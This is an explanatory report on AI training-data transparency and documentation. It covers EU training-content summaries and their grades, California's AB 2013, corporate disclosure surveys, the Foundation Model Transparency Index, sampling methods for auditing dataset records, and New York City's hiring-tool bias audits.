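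| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | A process for recording provenance | Depends on the organisation's own criteria | General duty to correct failures | Voluntary; certificate available |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Required for data quality | One of the qualities to consider | Measures, with no universal pass mark | Part of managing quality | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended in general terms | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary; no certificate |

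### What developers have filed in the EU

For months after Article 53 took effect, most leading developers filed nothing. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still filed no training-data summaries in March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had earlier criticised three companies for releasing models without meaningful summaries even though they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

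*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries and tests it on five. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has since applied the method more widely. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August, just after enforcement began, and 80 by early December. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines led to more summaries than the legal duty alone had.

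By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Of these, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency. Grades for usefulness were lower, with 27 summaries at D+ or below and 11 at B+ or above. The table shows a selection of developers.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
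| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

The right-hand column is preliminary. Google publishes one summary for a whole family of models, and a summary of a base model may legally cover versions derived from it. There may also be summaries that nobody has found. The EU has no central register, as Maynard points out in *EU AI Act*, and AIAL found some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documentation. AIAL found no summary for four IBM models, although *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) counts IBM among the more open developers.

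AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) details the faults. Most providers named Common Crawl, the web archive, as a source but did not say which version they used. Because each version covers a different period, website owners can't tell whether the data include their pages. No provider listed the domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, information that website owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, leaving it unclear whether it had used them. In its section on illegal content, xAI did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse.

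These grades reflect AIAL's own reading of the Act, and the AI Office may judge the summaries differently. The graders also have no access to the training data, so they grade only what a summary contains, and a false summary could get an A+.

### What developers have filed elsewhere

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents under AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that Anthropic's was the most detailed and tried to cover every required topic. But it judged none of the documents specific enough to protect personal data and copyright, or to help anyone press for changes in how developers choose their data. It attributed this to a gap between the goals of such laws and the information they require. A developer can address all twelve required topics without revealing whether a particular book or person's data is in the training set.

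Public bodies that buy AI receive similarly limited information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) scored 39 forms on which vendors had described their products to US public agencies. Sixteen vendors scored three out of three for explaining their product's uses and limits. Scores were lowest for training data and evaluation, where 22 of the 39 received one point. A vendor whose product runs on another company's model may not know much about the data, but a city deciding whether to use the product still needs that information.

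### Trade secrets

xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that datasets are valuable because competitors can't see them. Developers do spend heavily on choosing, filtering and mixing data, and a rival that knew the recipe could save much of that work. But AB 2013 asks for a summary, and the names of data sources reveal much less than the exact mixture. CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material that it obtained from other people.

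California replies that the law requires disclosure of facts that help consumers choose between products, which US courts treat as commercial speech and protect less than other speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems it increasingly depends on. According to the Open Markets Institute, basic disclosures can help reveal bias, copyright problems and market concentration.

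OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered California's questions in general terms, and xAI itself has published EU summaries for two versions of Grok, so laws like these seem unlikely to destroy trade secrets. But summaries this vague do little to help copyright owners or researchers, and a law that required more useful detail would face a stronger trade-secret objection.

Developers may also be vague because a list of scraped websites could help copyright owners sue them. AIAL notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, while Anthropic's summary names no scraped domains. Wanting to avoid lawsuits, though understandable, is not a trade-secret claim, and one purpose of Article 53 is to help copyright owners enforce their rights. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) argued from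 the start that the template was too weak to do this.

Confidential access avoids part of the conflict. Under the high-risk rules, regulators will be able to examine full documentation and datasets but must protect trade secrets. The public will then depend on regulators having enough staff and expertise to use that access.

More detail about a dataset's contents would not answer every question either. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that current laws leave out the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. The lender's file supports this. A public summary that read "100,000 loan applications from two lenders" would be accurate, but it would not show that the two lenders defined default differently.

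### Cost

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave more time to comply without easing those demands. Lawmakers partly agreed about the burden, acknowledging in the Omnibus that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more costly than expected. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to produce. These companies must still meet the same requirements for the data.

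Cost is a weaker excuse for poor public summaries. Small companies and publicly funded projects earned most of the best grades in AIAL's list, and Tech Policy Press argues that wealthy AI laboratories should be able to do as well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a developer that trains only on openly licensed text has less to investigate and less to hide. But a developer should be able to name its own crawler or the version of Common Crawl it used with very little work, if someone recorded this at the time.

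## What published records show about actual practice

The EU requires public summaries of training data only for general-purpose AI models. A company that uses AI to approve loans or screen job applicants doesn't have to publish one, so outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to disclose. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examines what 2,972 companies in 11 sectors have published. The Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters, collected the material through its AI Company Data Initiative.

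### How the Initiative read the documents

For each company, the Initiative gathered annual reports, web pages on responsible AI, privacy and cybersecurity policies and similar documents. A large language model used these to fill in the Initiative's questionnaire. It was instructed to answer a question only if a document explicitly gave the information. If the documents were vague or incomplete, it entered "insufficient information" and put any relevant text in a separate notes field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample.

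The Initiative also invited companies to correct and add to their entries, but the Foundation thanks only 14 for sharing their practices. The results therefore come almost entirely from public documents.

The sample favours large companies, so a small lender would be unlikely to appear. The Initiative ranked companies within each sector by market value and number of employees, and it took more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers. It aimed to draw about 60% of the sample from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones.

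The methodology gives no error rate for the language model's reading. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, gives a rough idea of how such a model can err. Its team had an AI agent and human researchers look for the same information about six companies, using 100 questions. On average, the agent missed information that people found on eight questions per company, and found information that people missed on 13. It did worse on questions about training data and the other resources used to build a model, where it missed information on up to eight questions per company and found extra information on at most one, probably because the answers lie deep in a few long documents. The agent dates from 2025 and had to search for documents as well as read them, so its error rates may not apply to the Initiative. But they are a reason to suspect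 that an automated reader misses more about data than about other subjects.

### Which companies the 76% refers to

*Responsible AI in practice* reports on its page of key statistics that 76% of "these companies" show no evidence of policies to evaluate the quality of the data used to train AI systems. The same page gives figures for the whole sample, for companies with an AI strategy and for companies that train their staff in AI, so readers can easily apply the 76% to the wrong group.

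It refers to companies that have published an AI strategy. Katie Fowler, the Foundation's director of responsible business, states this directly in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*. The detailed findings also give the matching 24% as a share of companies with AI strategies.

The regional results support this reading. About 15% of companies in Australasia, Europe, North America and the UK had published such a policy. In every other region, the share was 10% or less. The rate for all 2,972 companies therefore can't be much above 15%, so the 24% must describe a smaller group of companies.

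| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 2,972 |
| Published an AI strategy (43.7%) | About 1,299 |
| Of those, published a policy on training-data quality (24%) | About 312 |
| Of those, no evidence of such a policy (76%) | About 987 |

The 312 companies make up 10.5% of the whole sample. A few companies without an AI strategy may also have published a policy on training data, but the regional rates show that there can be only very few. There is no evidence of such a policy for nearly 90% of all 2,972 companies, so applying the 76% figure to the whole sample makes these policies look more common than they are.

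The report is also inconsistent about how many companies assess AI's effects on human rights. Its key statistics give the figure as 7% of companies that do some kind of impact assessment, but its detailed findings give it as 7% of all companies.

The 24% covers policies on AI systems that a company builds and on those it buys. Communication services and information technology had the highest rate of any sector, at about 25% of all companies. These companies often build AI products themselves, so they have more reason to examine training data than a mining company that buys its software.

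The regional figures are weak evidence that the AI Act has already changed what companies do. The Foundation and UNESCO connect the European rate with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the rates in North America and Australasia are about the same, and those requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Suppliers, deletion and model registries

About 260 companies, just under 9% of the sample and about one in five of those with an AI strategy, had published a policy on sharing data with outside AI suppliers. Such a policy matters because a company that hands over its data may lose control of them. If the hypothetical lender sent its loan file to a supplier without limiting reuse, the wrong default labels could end up in models unknown to the lender.

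Another question was whether users can have their data deleted and stop AI systems from processing it. The share of all companies that allow this is given as 16% in the text but 18% in a graphic on the same page. The share was 25% in Europe and the UK, and about 30% in information technology and finance.

The European rate is almost certainly too low. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Almost every large company holds personal data about customers or staff, so if only a quarter allowed deletion, most of the rest would be breaking the law. More likely, many companies describe this right in a general privacy policy that doesn't mention AI, and the language model, following its strict instructions, did not count it.

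Only 2.7% of companies, or about 80, reported having a formal registry of their AI models. The true share is probably higher, because companies have little reason to advertise an internal list. With a registry, a company has a list of models to check when a dataset turns out to be faulty. The lender's registry would have listed the collections model, but the lender would also have needed lineage records to discover that the model was trained on the wrong incomes. A larger share of companies, 15.4%, said they could trace the ethical effects of their AI systems to a responsible person or organisation.

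Public evidence of outside checks on fairness is even scarcer. About 9% of the 2,972 companies said they had controls to reduce bias, and 2% of those, or about five companies, said these controls included a third-party audit.

### What silence in public documents means

The Foundation and UNESCO warn that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction", but one of their own headings treats it as if it did, stating that only 16% of companies "allow" users to request deletion. Fowler does the same in writing that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments. The finding is that 72% do not report conducting any.

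The lender's datasheet is for internal use only. If the lender published nothing about its data, the Initiative would treat it the same as a company with no datasheets. A rival could count among the 24% by publishing a policy of checking all training data for quality, even if it never carried out the checks.

Even a detailed public policy can leave outsiders unsure how a company applies it. *Responsible AI in practice* includes a case study of the telecoms company Vodafone, whose AI framework allows the use of customer data in AI systems only where there is a clear legal basis. Outsiders can't tell from that rule how Vodafone's engineers decide whether a particular dataset qualifies. The case studies draw on information from the companies, and the Foundation and UNESCO say the studies should not be read as independently verified assessments.

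There is some evidence that companies know more than they publish, though it comes from developers of large models, which aren't typical companies. For its 2024 edition, the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked AI developers to submit reports instead of relying only on public documents. On average, each developer revealed new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 questions.

The 24% is therefore best read as a rough lower limit on the share of companies with an AI strategy that have a policy on training-data quality. The share that check their data could be below 24%, since some companies may ignore their own policies. The Stanford and Accenture average of 37% is probably too high, but it covers different measures and different companies, so the true rate may not lie between the two figures. The survey is the better evidence that most large companies lack such rules, since the Initiative's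 results mainly show how little an outsider can confirm.

### What AI developers disclose about their data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a few companies in more detail. Its latest edition, from 2025, scores 13 developers on 100 questions about their flagship models. A developer gets one point for each question on which it discloses enough information. Two members of the team scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The developers could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

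Twenty of the questions concern data:

- Twelve cover how the developer acquired its data, including the five largest sources of each kind, the name of its web crawler, and the pay and location of people who produced data for it.
- Three cover how it processed the data, and why.
- Five cover the data's properties: size, mix of languages, mix of subject areas, whether any outsider has access, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate the dataset.

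The table below converts the published percentages into points. The paper doesn't give separate totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they follow from its other figures.

| Developer | All questions (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
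| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40.7** | **3.7 (31%)** | **0.8 (15%)** |

IBM accounts for half the points for data properties. Without IBM, the average score falls from 15% to 8%. Five developers disclosed the size of their training data, the most common disclosure in this category. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported licensing deals between AI developers and publishers.

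No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust a high score. Seven developers named the models they built theirs from, which helps anyone tracing a fault from one model to the next.

Of the four practices, the index covers documentation and provenance best, with many questions about them. Its questions about representativeness cover only languages and subject areas, not which groups of people appear in the data. None of the 100 questions is about whether a developer has a plan for repairing a flawed dataset. The closest one is about deletion. The privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others do not explain whether or how the company removes a user's data from the training data on request. OpenAI's policy was clear enough to earn the point. Anthropic did not earn it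 because its policy left unclear how a deletion request affects models in training or planned for the future.

Developers earn points for disclosure, whatever the quality of their data, so one could get all 20 by fully describing a badly unrepresentative dataset. A developer can also earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it.

### Why the average rose and then fell

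The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025 (given as 40 in the paper's abstract). The method changed each time, so the rise and fall may not reflect real changes in openness.

| Edition | Developers | Average | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The team searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports |
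| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven developers submitted reports, and the team compiled the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from new information in developers' reports. In 2025 the team changed most of the 100 questions, with 55 new, 36 adapted from old ones and nine left the same. Some questions became stricter because vague answers had earned credit in earlier versions. Others became easier. For example, some now require only a developer's five largest data sources instead of all of them.

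The group of developers also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged about 22 points, while the nine developers that had also taken part in 2024 averaged 49. The paper gives the exact change for eight of those nine. Their scores fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the overall drop, and that fall partly reflects the new questions.

Scores also varied with who wrote the report. Developers that wrote their own averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the team compiled. The gap was widest for data, computing power and the other resources used to build a model. On 59% of those questions, only developers that had written their own reports scored. Some of the gap arises because secretive companies are less likely to write their own. On six questions that anyone could answer from public material, developers that wrote their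 own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

Some developers became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing its instructions to the people who create its data. Mistral's score on the resources used to build its model fell from 15 points to zero, though it had also moved from a model anyone could download to a closed one and did not submit a report. Seven of the nine returning developers scored lower than the year before. The other two, IBM and Writer, gained 31 and 16 points respectively.

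Developers gave several reasons for withholding information. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful examples where a developer is likely to collect them. Anthropic answered 27 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. IBM received full marks on data, which shows that a company can answer all the questions about data and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand to know what went into a model before they build on it. Developers that sell chatbots to the public face less pressure to disclose this.

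The 2025 edition covers models chosen in May of that year, before the EU required summaries of training content. Dozens of summaries have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what outsiders can now learn about developers' data sources. The team matched its data questions to the categories in the EU's template and expects the next edition to show an improvement.

### Models that anyone can download

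A developer can publish a model's weights without revealing much about its data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with an account of its training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases described as open and found that, in August 2026, none provided the required account. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate this shortcoming. The report also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code.

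The Foundation Model Transparency Index also found that developers that release model weights differ widely in how much they disclose about their data. Five of the 13 developers it assessed had released the weights of their flagship models. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs scored well on disclosing how they acquired their data, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got no more than four of the 12 points.

### How the results are likely to err

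None of these sources measures whether the documented systems treat people fairly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time do not exist. The available figures therefore could not show whether more disclosure by developers had narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Likely error |
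|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Companies with an AI strategy that publish a policy on training-data quality | 24% | Too low as a count of policies, since many are internal. May be too high as a count of companies that carry out checks |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Companies with an AI strategy that publish a policy on sharing data with AI suppliers | About 20% | Too low, because such terms are often in private contracts |
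| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | All companies that publicly offer deletion of data used by AI systems | 16% or 18% | Much too low where the law already gives people this right |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | All companies that report a registry of AI models | 2.7% | Too low, because few companies advertise internal tools |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Disclosure by 13 developers of how they acquired data | 31% of points | Too low as a measure of what developers know, and probably out of date since the EU summaries |
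| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Disclosure by the same developers of the data's size, make-up and availability | 15% of points | Too high for a typical developer, because IBM earned half the points |
| Mozilla | Notable open releases with a full account of their training data | 0 of 16 | Could be too low for open models in general, since it leaves out less prominent ones |
| Stanford and Accenture survey, for comparison | Data measures that companies say they require for all relevant AI systems | 37% on average | Probably too high, because executives tend to flatter their companies |

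## Checking an organisation's claim and holding it to account

Public documents rarely show whether a company does what it says about its datasets. An auditor, a regulator or a large customer can often ask for more evidence, but a company that does very little work on its datasets can easily produce some of what they receive.

### Evidence from weak to strong

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
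|---|---|---|
| A policy | Someone in charge approved a rule | Staff may ignore it |
| A template | Staff have a form to fill in | Every copy may be blank |
| A filled-in record | Somebody wrote about this dataset | The answers may be guesses, copied or out of date |
| A record that matches the data | The record was true on the day of the check | People may use the data without reading it |
| A logged case in which a record led to a repair | The record changed what somebody did | It may be the only such case |

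Financial auditors rank evidence on similar grounds. Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable independent source, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it consists of original documents. Asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. Gathering more evidence does not make up for its poor quality, so ten data policies support an organisation's claim little more than one does.

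By this ranking, an executive's survey answer is weaker than a written policy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reaches about the third row, because certification doesn't normally test the data itself.

The biggest step is from the third row to the fourth. If the hypothetical lender had copied the datasheet from its city file, whose definition of default was wrong for rural borrowers, a reader who checked only for gaps would approve it. Even if a record matches the data, a model trained on that data can still be unfair.

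### A test in four steps

1. Draw datasets at random from the organisation's inventory, its list of all the datasets it holds.
2. Compare each dataset's record with the data.
3. Trace one model back to its sources, and one source forward to every model that used it.
4. Ask for the last three remediation cases.

The examiner should choose the datasets, the model and the source, because a company that chooses them itself will show its best work. The examiner should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a missing record, a wrong row count, an unmentioned source or a wrong definition of a label. If nobody can find a dataset's record or open its files, it is safest to count that as a failure too.

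Software can do part of the comparison in minutes by counting the rows, recomputing the content hash, listing the fields and checking that the dates fall within the stated collection period. Checking what a column means takes longer because the examiner needs the original evidence. For the lender's default labels, that evidence is each borrower's repayment history.

Checking a few records for each label from each source can reveal errors that a sample of the whole file would probably miss. Only 720 of the lender's 100,000 labels are wrong, so 20 records drawn from the whole file would include a wrong label only about 13% of the time. But 60% of the rural bank's 1,200 "default" labels are wrong, so five records drawn from those would include a wrong label 99% of the time.

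### How many datasets to check

If 5% of a company's datasets had faulty records, each one drawn at random would have a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 59 in a row would all pass is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, so 59 datasets with no failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 5%. (With 58, the chance is just over 5%.) Auditors usually look up such limits in a table like McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which gives these figures:

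| Datasets checked | Failures found | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14.0% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.6% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |

The 5% limit is a convention. PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests 5% or less for an auditor who will rely heavily on a control without testing it in other ways, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. A buyer who accepts a 10% limit needs to check only 29 datasets, provided none fails. US inspectors of medical device makers use a stricter table. For a 5% limit, FDA's *Sampling Plans* specifies 72 records with no failure, which is consistent with allowing a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

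A company with faulty records for only 1% of its datasets would still have about a 45% chance of at least one failure in a sample of 59, so a single failure doesn't prove bad practice. But the examiner shouldn't keep sampling until the result looks better. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 datasets from the start. An examiner who planned for 59, found one failure and then extended the sample to 93 would have about a 7.5% chance of passing a company whose true failure rate is 5%.

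The arithmetic assumes a large inventory. For a company with 100 datasets, checking 45 and finding no failures is enough. When there are about 30 records or fewer, the FDA suggests reading them all.

Random sampling also treats every dataset as equally important, although a fault in the credit model's training table does far more harm than one in the branch planning table. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't accept the risk of missing a fault in it, and to sample from the rest. The lender's examiner could check every dataset used for decisions about people and a random sample of 59 of the others. The failure rate among the datasets used for decisions about people would not apply to the others.

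### Why an incomplete inventory defeats the test

A random sample can only include datasets on the list. Suppose a company lists 500 datasets, all well documented, and has another 100 that nobody listed or documented. A sample of 59 from the list would contain no undocumented datasets and would support a failure rate below 5%, but the true rate for all 600 is 17%. The missing datasets are also likely to be the worst documented, because a team that makes an informal copy seldom writes a datasheet for it. The lender's collections team, for example, made an informal copy without a datasheet.

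The PCAOB notes that in accounting, too, sampling the recorded items can't reveal the omitted ones. To look for purchases missing from a company's books, an auditor can start from later payments and check whether each one has a matching entry. Similarly, an examiner of datasets can start from storage systems, training logs or data suppliers' invoices, and look for each dataset in the inventory. If 59 files drawn at random from the training logs are all in the inventory, it probably omits fewer than 5% of the files in those logs. This check still misses data used for training on an employee's own laptop.

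AI tools are easier to count than datasets, but in 2026 the state comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its tools. The city relied on its agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't show how many are missing.

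### Tracing and repairs

For the backward trace, the examiner picks a model in use and asks which versions of the data, code and settings produced it. The examiner then recomputes the hash of the stored training table and compares it with the one in the log. Rerunning one of the logged joins is a stronger check, since the result should match the stored table exactly.

The forward trace is harder to pass. If the examiner picks the supplier's file of 8,000 applications, the lender should name both the credit model and the collections model. The examiner can then search for tables that contain the supplier's batch number to check whether the lender missed any. One trace in each direction shows whether the company can trace its data and how long that takes, though it can't give a failure rate. A company that needs six weeks to list the affected models will leave them running for that long after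 it discovers a fault.

Asking for the last three remediation cases, instead of three examples, stops the company from choosing its best. Each file should contain the first report of the fault, how someone found it, the plan, the old and new versions of the data, and the result of the agreed test of success. If a new user read the datasheet and noticed that its definition of default didn't suit the task, the documentation helped someone find the fault. If a customer complained, the repair shows that the company responds to complaints, but it is little evidence that the documentation works.

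Some companies will have no cases to show, which is rarely a good sign. Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in all ten of the popular test datasets they examined, so a company with hundreds of datasets and no recorded repairs has probably not looked for faults.

### What accountability requires

A company could pass all four steps without being accountable to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court. Bovens was writing about European government, but the relationship has the same parts when the actor is a company, such as the lender.

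| Part of the relationship | What the lender's records contribute | What they can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Dated entries on who merged the files and under which rule | A duty to explain, without which the lender can choose what to reveal |
| Questions | Names, versions and restrictions to ask about | Access to the data, and people able to understand it |
| Judgement | A stated use to compare with the actual use | A standard for what is acceptable |
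| Consequences | Evidence of what the lender knew and when | The power to fine it, stop the model or take business elsewhere |

Bovens holds that transparency is not accountability, because publishing information doesn't mean any particular forum will examine it. The lender could put its datasheet on its website and never receive a question. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum never imposes any. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for instance, can often only expose a problem and leave parliament to act on it. Similarly, an auditor who finds the lender's wrong labels depends on a regulator or a client to act on them.

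A buyer has the most power before signing. The contract can give the buyer the right to inspect records, require the seller to report faults within a set number of days, and let the buyer end the contract if the seller doesn't repair them. Investors seldom see the data, but they can ask for an independent examiner's report with the number of datasets sampled, the number that failed, and the method used to test the inventory for omissions. A regulator may have a legal right to all of this information but too few staff to use it.

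### What outsiders can find after an incident

People most need an explanation after an AI system has caused harm or public concern. Worth and colleagues, mostly at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, studied what the public could then learn about the data behind such systems. They started with 135 incidents from January 2022 to March 2024 in a public database, all of which had reports that mentioned data. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, 54 systems remained.

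The 29 systems whose underlying model could not be identified were mostly self-driving cars, face recognition and recommendation programs. The 25 with an identifiable model were mostly chatbots and image generators, whose makers tend to publicise model names.

Worth and colleagues scored these 25 models on ten questions about data, taken from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. A partial answer could earn a point. The average score was two out of ten, and nine models scored zero.

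| Information about the data | Models that disclosed it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| How the developer selected and cleaned it | 10 |
| How the developer filtered out harmful content | 10 |
| Size | 9 |
| Sources | 6 |
| Whether it contains personal information | 3 |
| Who created it | 2 |
| Whether it contains copyrighted material | 1 |
| Licences | 0 |

One researcher chose and scored the systems using only public documents in English, and the team did not ask the companies to correct the results, so the scores may be somewhat too low. On the other hand, the team had already dropped 23 incidents whose reports didn't clearly name a system or model, and those are probably the hardest to investigate. The study also predates the EU's public summaries, which would now be enough to answer some of these questions for chatbots and image generators, but not for most of the other 29 systems.

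In Bovens's terms, the forum often can't even ask a useful question. A regulator can order a company to name the model and open its files, but a journalist or an injured person usually can't.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often people of each sex and race advance or score highly. It divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to give an impact ratio. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

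Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the applicants whose details were known. Missing data can change the result a lot. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so that the women's impact ratio is 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If they all advanced, it would rise to about 1.27.

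Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could test might actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

The source of the data was often as doubtful. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applications. Some of these used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats anyone.

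The law requires auditors to state where their data came from and how many people in it had an unknown race or sex, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Auditors who use test data must also explain why they used it and how they obtained it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. But the law sets few standards for the data itself. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that the mix of people in some published audits suggests the data didn't come from New York, and recommends requiring local data. It also criticises a rule that lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small groups may be the most exposed to bias.

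Outsiders can't easily tell who is breaking the law, because employers have wide freedom to decide whether their tool falls under it. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation, which *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance". There is no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies to compare the two years.

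In December 2025 the New York state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

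The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. Employers who don't expect to be fined have little reason to improve their data. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The demonstrations could matter more than additional paperwork because they let the forum see the tools for itself.

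### Whether documentation replaces change

New York's experience supports the common criticism that organisations produce documents to avoid changing anything. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, make a related criticism of the Canadian government's AI register, which lists 409 systems across 42 federal bodies. They found that it describes what the tools do but leaves out much about the judgement and training staff need to use them, and about how staff handle uncertain results. They warn that such registers can offer "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system but can't challenge it. The study examined the register's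 entries, not the departments' behaviour, so it can't show that officials substituted the register for other oversight. The register does give auditors a list to start from, which New York City can't yet fully provide.

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence about their use. They identified four ways documentation could improve an organisation's conduct. It can inform people who use a system, help teams work together on risks, make its writers think about ethics, and encourage better working practices. They also found obstacles, including too little time and reward for the work, poor communication between teams, and staff who see a problem but lack the power to act on it.

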